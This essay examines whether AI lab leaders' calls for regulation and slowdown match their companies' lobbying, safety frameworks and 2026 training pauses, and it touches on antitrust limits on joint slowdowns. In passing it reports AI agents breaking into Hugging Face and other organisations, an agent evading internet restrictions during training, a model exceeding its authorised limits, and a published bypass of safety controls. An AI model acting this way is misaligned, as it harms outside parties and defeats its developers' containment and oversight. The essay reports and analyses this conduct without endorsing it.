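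Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, set up Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action supports stronger safety rules and opposes federal attempts to cancel state laws. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* quoted Anthropic's condition that the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a connected super PAC, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reported that other Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in the same quarter, and that money can go to campaigns.

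Anthropic's condition restricts Public First Action less than it appears to. If the group would have spent $20 million of other donors' money on public education anyway, it can use Anthropic's money for that and spend the other $20 million elsewhere. The group does not publish its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has done this.

| Filings to 20 October 2026 | Primaries | General election |
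|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | About $26 million | About $8 million |
| Groups that want stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

These figures come from a CNBC analysis summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The side that wants more regulation spent slightly more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put the total at over $180 million, because it counted donations to such groups on both sides from AI companies, their executives and investors, not only the groups' spending on candidates.

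The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Think Big spent about $8.3 million against him, and a committee that CNBC called Anthropic-backed spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, based on an analysis of the filings. Bores lost in June, 35% to 39%, but told The Intercept that the spending had raised AI's profile as an issue.

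Leading the Future did worse in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. American Mission and another committee had spent $4.8 million on Graham, the losing Senate candidate in South Carolina. Public First had also backed several losing Republicans, but it did better with Democrats. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who was leading in his race for Congress when TechCrunch reported the results (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

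Public opinion may explain some of the leaders' new interest in regulation. In a CNBC poll, 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% thought they should continue. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". He is a political opponent, but he has a point about the Brockmans' donation, and OpenAI's reply that the donation was personal does not fully answer it. The New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. Brockman may have changed his mind, or the donations may only have become embarrassing.

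### What leaders asked for and what their companies did

| Company | What its leaders asked for | What the company did | What it objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences (2023); mandatory national rules (2026) | Lobbied to narrow the EU Act; opposed SB 1047; sought relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation; backed a liability shield in Illinois; backed the FRONTIER Act | In Europe, the rule; in California, the level of government; in 2025, in effect, any binding rule |
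| Anthropic | Tests before release (2023); disclosure (2025); government power to block training or release (2026) | Had SB 1047 softened, then leaned towards it; opposed the ten-year ban on state laws; backed SB 53; hesitated over the RAISE Act, then welcomed it; opposed the liability shield | The design of SB 1047 and of the first RAISE Act |
| Google | A pause if everyone joined; an industry standards body (Hassabis, 2026) | Lobbied to narrow the EU Act; opposed SB 1047; asked Washington to override state rules | In Europe, the rule; in the United States, mostly the level of government |
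| xAI | Regulation of AI, for decades (Musk) | Musk backed SB 1047; the company signed part of the EU code and sued Colorado | The rule in Colorado |

Meta is missing from the table because Zuckerberg has not asked for a slowdown or for binding rules on frontier models, so Meta's opposition to SB 1047 does not contradict his public position.

The leaders could be sincere despite several of these gaps. Altman could believe that future models need licences and that GPT-3 did not belong in Europe's high-risk class. Amodei could want strong rules and still have thought in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to write them, which would explain his company's caution over SB 1047. The gap is easiest to explain for Hassabis, because he ran a subsidiary and Alphabet decides what Google lobbies for. But that also limits what we can infer from his offers about what Google would do.

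OpenAI's conduct between 2024 and early 2026 is harder to explain. Altman may have come to think that regulation would give China the lead, as his 2025 testimony suggests. If so, he was sincere both times, but his 2023 request for regulation no longer held, and nobody should have treated it as a standing offer. He would still have to explain why OpenAI told California that regulation was Washington's job while asking Washington for no binding rule. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is worse, and concern about China does not explain it. Altman had told the Senate that companies should bear clear responsibility for the harm they do, and his company then backed a bill to excuse them from responsibility for the largest harms.

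Brockman's donations show the widest gap between what a leader said and what he did. His money helped defeat the sponsor of a law that OpenAI had publicly welcomed six months earlier. In November he signed a proposal for limits that could delay AI development, which is close to what Leading the Future exists to prevent. OpenAI can say it is not responsible for its president's private spending, but Brockman can't.

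## Have any of them slowed down or held back at their own cost?

A lab loses time as soon as it stops training, so its pauses and delays are better evidence of what its leaders want than its lobbying is. Before the events of summer 2026, several labs had also put in writing when they would stop and when a rival's behaviour would excuse them from stopping.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar ones. Anthropic accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). The pledge did not depend on what anyone else did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic kept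 it in later versions of the framework.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google did say that its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Its reason was that some safeguards do little good unless every leading lab has them, and Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem". A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anybody who steals them can run the model. If Google guards its weights well and an equally capable rival does not, thieves will steal from the rival, and the world will be hardly any safer.

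This reasoning is good for theft and misuse, but weaker for the danger that a lab's own system escapes its control. A lab that contains its own agents prevents the harm they would have done, no matter how careless its rivals are.

Two months later, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. "We may adjust our requirements," it wrote in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The line drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. The full clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is stricter than that sentence. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has acted this way, and may then adjust only if:

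- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it says publicly that it is making the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

The last condition could still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

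By September 2025 Google had removed the sentence about its adoption depending on others. But in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, Google considers rivals' models when judging whether a release is acceptable. It says that if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This applies to the risk that outsiders misuse a released model.

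Anthropic went furthest. On 24 February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when it would still hold back for the sake of safety:

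| Situation | What Anthropic promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match them, and to delay until it can |
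| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" roughly means able to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The table leaves out the usual state of the race, in which several labs are close together and at least one may be careless, and Anthropic did not promise to delay in that case. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

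### Pressure or preference?

Anthropic gives the structural explanation and adds that a careful lab that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

But Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too in the post announcing the change. It said its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most of the biological tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to show that the models were safe, but the tests were too easy to show that they were dangerous. It also said that Washington had lost interest in safety and that one company could not meet the strictest standards alone, citing a report from the RAND research institute that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".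 Even a lab without rivals would face that last problem, but it could respond by waiting, so competition explains why Anthropic did not want to be bound to wait.

Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to pressure that it expected. And if rivals had been its only worry, it could have kept the pledge and added an exception like OpenAI's. OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place unless OpenAI can confirm that a rival has been reckless, while under Anthropic's new policy, development of the most capable models continues unless Anthropic has strong evidence that it is well ahead or that everyone else is careful. Evidence about other labs is hard to get, so this difference matters a lot, and the policy Anthropic chose lets it continue when in doubt.

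The clauses therefore show that labs worry about being the only one to stop, and that they also wanted more freedom than they needed to address that worry.

### Musk's signature and Musk's company

Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training AI systems beyond GPT-4's level. It was published on 22 March 2023, 13 days after he registered xAI in Nevada. The signatories wanted governments to impose the halt if the labs did not quickly agree to one.

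The halt would barely have affected xAI, which had no model to stop training. xAI presented its first model, Grok, that November and said GPT-4 was better. So xAI could have built Grok without violating the pause, while OpenAI would have lost six months. Signing the letter was therefore in the interest of a founder with a new lab.

He may still have meant it, given his earlier warnings. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build a good version. Many people in his position have reasoned the same way. But he was voluntarily adding a competitor to a race he wanted to stop.

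### What the labs stopped in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic said Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents and similar ones at Meta and Google. Google's incidents happened in May, and the company disclosed them in September only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

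OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped parts of their work. The dates and lengths of the pauses given below come mostly from the companies, through OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), and press reports of OpenAI's later announcements.

| Time in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or put off | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
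| Summer | Anthropic | Some riskier training environments, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident of new safeguards |
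| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date given |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. Agents can do damage at this stage because they practise on real computer systems, sometimes with internet access.

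### The summer pauses

Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which it tests models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams had stopped developing new features. The reassigned teams had to meet security targets.

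Karpf put Anthropic's pay for entry-level jobs at $400,000. At that rate, 150 engineers cost $60 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. They were under 3% of its staff, based on Trask's workforce figures from July. Anthropic probably lost more from the missing features than it spent on the salaries, but it still added $10 billion to its annualised revenue in October, so the pause did it no visible harm.

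A selfish company would have done much of this. Anthropic had just found out that its own software was breaking into other companies, and another break-in could bring lawsuits or a ban. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said it began moving the engineers in April, three months before it disclosed the attacks, which counts in its favour. But Anthropic also announced Mythos that month, a model that could find thousands of security holes, and it had good commercial reasons to protect such a model from theft.

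The cost of OpenAI's two-week pause is harder to estimate. If its annualised revenue was growing by $3 billion a month and the pause delayed all of that growth by two weeks, OpenAI would lose about $1.4 billion over the following year. The true cost was surely lower, since its existing products stayed on sale and only some of its training stopped.

OpenAI had also promised a stop like this. Its 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of any model with critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. This promise had no exception for a close rival, though the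 rival clause might have supplied one. But the commitment lasted only until OpenAI wrote a new standard, so OpenAI decided when its own pause could end.

OpenAI's late-September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, then stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. It is hard to say whether a selfish company would have done the same. After Hugging Face, OpenAI had strong reason to avoid another attack, and it evidently did not trust its own containment. But asking a chatbot a question is a minor breach, and a company that cared only about speed might have fixed the filter and continued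 its other work.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, so the account of the incident does not rely on OpenAI alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic are the main sources for how long each pause lasted and how much they stopped over the summer.

### A release held back and a stop that Anthropic did not choose

Amodei wrote in November that at many points Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz answered in thezvi that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though this hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice because of its circumstances.

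In April, Anthropic held back its Mythos model, calling it too dangerous for the public and giving it to about forty companies instead, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get in on the day of the announcement. By June, Anthropic was selling a new public model, Fable 5, which led every major benchmark according to The Next Web, so it had given up about two months of public sales of its best work. Anthropic could still use Mythos itself, so the restricted release is little evidence that its research slowed.

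On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, after somebody published a way round Fable's safety controls. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company had to switch both models off for all customers worldwide. Anthropic thought the weakness was minor and sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate.

Amodei had called for faster government action two days earlier. His resistance was not necessarily hypocritical, because he wanted the government to act on test results and the company believed this order was based on a trivial flaw. But the shutdown is not evidence of whether he would choose to stop, so it should not count as one of Anthropic's sacrifices.

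### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's shares

In late September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI kept selling GPT-6, so the revenue it lost was what customers would have paid for GPT-6.1 beyond what they already paid for GPT-6. Judging by the version number, GPT-6.1 was an update, so the loss was probably modest, though rivals would have had more time to catch up. A self-interested company might well have made the same choice, because few businesses would trust their files to an agent that exceeds its instructions. The market rewards caution here, as Askell and colleagues thought it did for drug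 companies.

Altman also decided not to take OpenAI public in 2026. Judging by Anthropic's sale, this postponed a chance to raise a very large sum. But OpenAI kept the shares it would have sold, and it could still raise money privately, as it always had. The decision would slow its models only if it ran short of money for computing power. It would also have been awkward for OpenAI to describe its risks to investors soon after its agents had attacked another firm. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Altman wants to go slower, though it may have temporarily cost him more money than anything else on the list.

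### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is the most informative of these acts because he said no incident had prompted it. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and better protection of its model weights before training another generation of models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, adds that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

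During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models efficiently) to safety and security work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. These people improve the models, so moving them sets Anthropic back more than moving 100 average employees would. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

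If six weeks without pretraining set back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, the company would lose about $14 billion over the following year at October's rate. That is a rough ceiling on the cost. If the delay had a tenth of that effect, the loss would be $1.4 billion, which still would not be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. With about 18 billion shares, that added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, many times the highest estimate of the delay's cost. We cannot attribute the rise to the delay, because reports had appeared the day before that Anthropic was about to publish a paper on how its models could break encryption. Investors might also have heard that its next model was so powerful that it needed extra safeguards. Still, if they had thought a six-week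 delay would make Anthropic lose its place in the race, the shares should have fallen.

There are also selfish reasons for such a delay:

- Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from thieves.
- The chips reserved for pretraining can serve customers in the meantime. That would suit a company that has to rent capacity from Musk.
- Labs do not pretrain continuously. A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one set of models and reached a natural gap.

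Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed that it would otherwise have started in November. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible because nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed the July letter. Anthropic is also now a listed company, and shareholders can sue over false statements. But an employee or a court could more easily show that training had secretly continued than that Anthropic had always planned to start in January.

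The earlier example of a costly signal assumed that half of sincere leaders and a tenth of insincere ones would carry out an expensive act of restraint. Given these side benefits, suppose that a quarter of insincere leaders would delay for six weeks. Someone who started at even odds would then think Amodei 67% likely to be sincere, instead of 83%.

If the relevant terms had not changed since February, he also did more than Anthropic had promised. The February policy required Anthropic to delay only if it was clearly ahead or if all its competitors were demonstrably careful. In his essay, he described American labs as a few months apart at most, which fits neither case. Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause and then partly paused.

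### Fourteen days before a new model may help

Gangwar reports that Anthropic now assesses the risks of training runs inside the company, in addition to its 14-day wait. The wait would allow up to 26 generations of models a year, so it doesn't limit their number in practice.

Waiting does lose Anthropic some research time. If a new model makes its research 20% faster than the old one did, Anthropic loses 20% of 14 days, or just under three days of progress, by going two weeks without it. If the gain is 50%, it loses a week. At the lower figure, it would lose 12 to 18 days under the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. The voluntary wait is much milder, as we would expect from a leader who feels he can hold back only a little on his own.

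A lab acting only in its own interest might also adopt the 14-day rule, because two weeks of testing is sensible for a new system that will write much of the company's code, especially after an earlier one hacked three organisations. So far, the only evidence that Anthropic observes the wait is its own word. Amodei called his company's measures first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time", so for now it can drop them at any time.

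### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators could check most of these claims. An evaluator with access to the records of Anthropic's computing clusters could see whether a large pretraining run had started before January, or whether researchers were using a model on its third day.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz credits the labs for letting evaluators in, but he thinks the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He believes the labs stopped short of giving evaluators employee-like access partly because even a well-meaning lab finds it expensive and annoying.

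METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about an AI company. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. Some weeks before the November essay, METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Anthropic could have kept that estimate private. The estimate supports Amodei's case for rules on pace, but it also shows that his own company had been speeding up while he called for the industry to slow down.

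Evaluators cost a lab little money. The main drawback for the lab is the risk that they leak a secret or publish something embarrassing, and labs have reduced that risk by restricting access. A selfish company might also volunteer early if it expected the law to require evaluators soon, so that it could influence how the system works.

### How long can one lab wait?

In 2026, Anthropic halted some training and stopped work on new features, and its revenue kept growing quickly. The same year, OpenAI stopped much of its training twice in two months and kept selling its products. These cases disprove the claim that no lab can slow down alone, if that claim means that any delay is ruinous.

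The summer pauses are a poor test, however, because the two companies stopped at roughly the same time after similar incidents, and neither fell far behind the other. Anthropic's November delay is a better test, since Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about a month. Whether the delay set Anthropic back will not be clear until its next model can be compared with competitors' models.

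Even then, the test will only cover a short delay. Amodei put American labs at "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American rival. A lab could do that once or twice before losing its lead. But if METR's estimate is right, the delay was small compared with the acceleration that prompted it. Even a complete six-week stop would leave Anthropic moving about 1.8 times as fast over a year as it did the year before.

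A leader who cares only about safety may still have a reason not to wait longer. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Amodei might think AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there quickly and 60% if somebody else gets there first. Let *p* be the chance that Anthropic is first. Suppose a delay makes Anthropic's own AI safer by *y*, and lowers its chance of being first by *x*. The chance of a good outcome then changes by

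*p* · *y* − *x* · (0.8 + *y* − 0.6).

If *p* is 40%, a short delay that adds 2 points of safety and lowers *p* by 3 points raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 points. A long delay that adds 6 points of safety and lowers *p* by 20 points reduces that chance by nearly 3 points. These numbers are guesses, but if they are right, a leader would rationally delay for six weeks and refuse to delay for a year.

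The answer depends mostly on the gap between 80% and 60%. If Amodei thought his rivals were as careful as Anthropic, the change would be *y* · (*p* − *x*), which is positive for any delay that leaves him some chance of being first. He should then wait for as long as waiting makes his AI safer. So for a leader like this, the obstacle to slowing down alone is his belief that his lab is safer than the others. Musk had a similar belief when he founded xAI, and so did the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, but they cannot all be right.

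## What followed when rival leaders backed a slowdown in September 2026?

A leader who thinks his lab is safer than the others loses most of his reason to keep racing if they slow down too. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed a slower pace, within nine hours by Berkowitz's count. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, soon supported them. The following weeks were the best test so far of whether leaders who say they would slow down if their rivals did would actually do so.

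No joint limit on training came of it. On 2 December VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement" and models that were still getting more powerful. OpenAI stopped some training in late September and Anthropic put off a training run in November, but each acted alone. The agreements that people did reach were these:

| Date in 2026 | Who agreed | What they agreed | What they left open |
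|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis | AI development should be paced | By how much, and who would check |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI, each for itself | To admit embedded evaluators | How much the evaluators may see |
| 25 September | The United States and China | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and further talks | Whether either country would slow down |
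| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies | Internal controls and outside audits | Any penalty, and any limit on pace |

The leaders can point to several obstacles, but each one excuses them only if it was real, they could not remove it themselves, and they tried to get others to remove it.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the law only to unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning a court will not ask whether they had a good purpose. Courts judge most others under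 the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Judges are hard on output limits because these limits hurt customers. When one lab slows down alone, its customers can move to a rival with a better model, but if all the labs slow down together, customers have nowhere to go and pay the same price for a worse product than they would have had. Leaders prefer to slow down together because their customers can't leave, which is also why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel.

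Safety is a weak defense in these cases. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because it is up to Congress to decide whether competition is good for an industry. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court regards as a plain restriction of output.

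A court might not see every kind of pacing that way, though. Holland & Knight describe a capability checkpoint at which a model that can hack software on its own must pass certain alignment tests before its developer can continue developing it. That would slow only the labs that lack the safeguards. They also say that a promise to "collectively slow capability development" looks very different from a promise to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable. The second step of Amodei's plan included both common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Most of the legal risk comes from the limits, so antitrust law does not explain why the labs had no common standards by December.

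Even a public offer can carry antitrust risk. In 2004 an executive of Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, told investors the terms on which his company would end a price war with its only major rival. The Federal Trade Commission called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. "I would slow down if they did" has the same form, although Hassabis's version at Davos was much too vague to work as an offer.

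Under antitrust law, asking for a law is far safer for leaders than making promises to one another, because the Supreme Court has held for decades that competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that restricts competition. This may be part of why Amodei's second essay was mostly about legislation, though he also argued that only a law could bind everyone.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

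On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that this makes paid subscriptions worth less. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules.

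The plaintiffs have to show that the labs made an agreement, and four competitors who reach the same opinion on the same day have not necessarily made one. Private talks beforehand would help the plaintiffs more. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) mentions an alleged working group of labs that had existed since July, and a Reuters report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety coordination for several weeks. Hetzscholdt had ChatGPT write this commentary, so it is a weak source for either claim. Labs can also discuss testing for biological weapons without agreeing on how fast to improve their models.

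The harm may be even harder to show. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the alleged deal made models improve more slowly, and Google released four frontier models in the two months after it.

To win, the plaintiffs must persuade the court that the statements of 12 September amounted to a real agreement. The companies' simplest defence is that their leaders were expressing opinions and bound nobody, which is also what the leaders' critics say. Using that defence would not amount to admitting insincerity, because a sincere company would have the same reason to use it.

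The case had made little progress by the end of November. As of 3 October, the court had not yet certified a class, so the four plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of all subscribers (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). SpaceXAI then tried to split off from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural and did not settle whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

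How much should a lawsuit like this frighten a leader? Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times what they lost. Suppose that 50 million people pay $20 a month, and that a year of joint slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5% less. They lose

50 million × $240 × 0.05 = $600 million,

and the companies would owe $1.8 billion between them. That is a lot of money, but Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $81 billion a year in October. A leader who believes that racing could kill millions of people should be willing to pay his share.

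Criminal liability is more worrying, because the Sherman Act allows prison sentences of up to ten years. Prosecutors normally save these for secret price-fixing and bid-rigging, and a public safety pact would be an unusual case to prosecute. But a leader who planned a slowdown against the president's wishes could not rule out prosecution. In the post rejecting the idea, Trump wrote that his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

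### Lawful ways to slow down

The labs had several legal options, and some of them needed nobody's permission:

- **Acting alone.** Any lab may delay its own models for its own reasons.
- **Common safety tests.** A court would probably judge these under the rule of reason, as it does most industry standards.
- **Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act softens antitrust law for joint research ventures, and limits damages to the actual loss if the members notify the government. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection. An agreement about how fast to go is not research.
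- **Asking first.** A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, and the department may reply with a "business review letter". The letter would not stop a private lawsuit like the subscribers'.
- **A waiver or a law.** The government could permit certain agreements, or set the limit itself.

Amodei had identified the legal obstacle before anyone sued. In the essay that started these events, he asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Hetzscholdt's commentary, WIRED reported that OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would break the law.

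The government had made the uncertainty worse in December 2024, when the antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, complained that this left "millions of businesses in the dark", according to LexBlog, and the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, due by April 2026. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), called the withdrawal a costly error and asked for "safe harbors", rules that tell companies which agreements are definitely allowed.

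Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". There is good reason for suspicion, because the most useful early steps are already legal and an exemption that let competitors talk about pace would also let them learn about each other's launch plans. Altman weakened the case for waiting when he said that OpenAI could work on safety without an exemption. But a joint speed limit, which the leaders said they wanted, is the only item on Amodei's list that none of the other routes safely covers. A waiver that covered only a joint speed limit, with an official present at the talks, would be hard to abuse.

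So antitrust law was an obstacle to a joint speed limit, and the leaders could not remove it themselves, but it did little to hinder anything else.

In another lawsuit, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sought the opposite outcome. On 12 November, they asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported. They rely on California's unfair competition law and cite AI-assisted cyberattacks. A court order would bind all five companies, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. The non-profits want much more than any of the leaders has offered, and a company accused of endangering the public has ordinary reasons to fight the suit. Still, a leader who wants a court or a government to bind everyone could say which parts of such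 an order he would accept.

### The president says no

In Ireland on 13 September, reporters asked Trump about the slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way (Ruwitch, 2026, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*). He then wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Hindustan Times, *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*). He also called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" (The Week, *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*).

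Vice President JD Vance felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, and thought it might be a "trojan horse". He said the labs already had the power to prevent bad outcomes, adding, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." That is good advice if a lab's own models are the only danger, but it does not help a leader who fears that a rival will build dangerous ones anyway. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that industries could "self-regulate" and that hasty rules would make the US lose the race to China.

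House Democrats demanded that Johnson cancel a recess to pass AI rules. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed requiring companies to build a "kill switch" into their models. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote, according to Common Dreams. Of these proposals, the ban comes closest to meeting the leaders' condition that their rivals stop too. But Amodei considers stopping undesirable, and the law he outlined in November was much milder.

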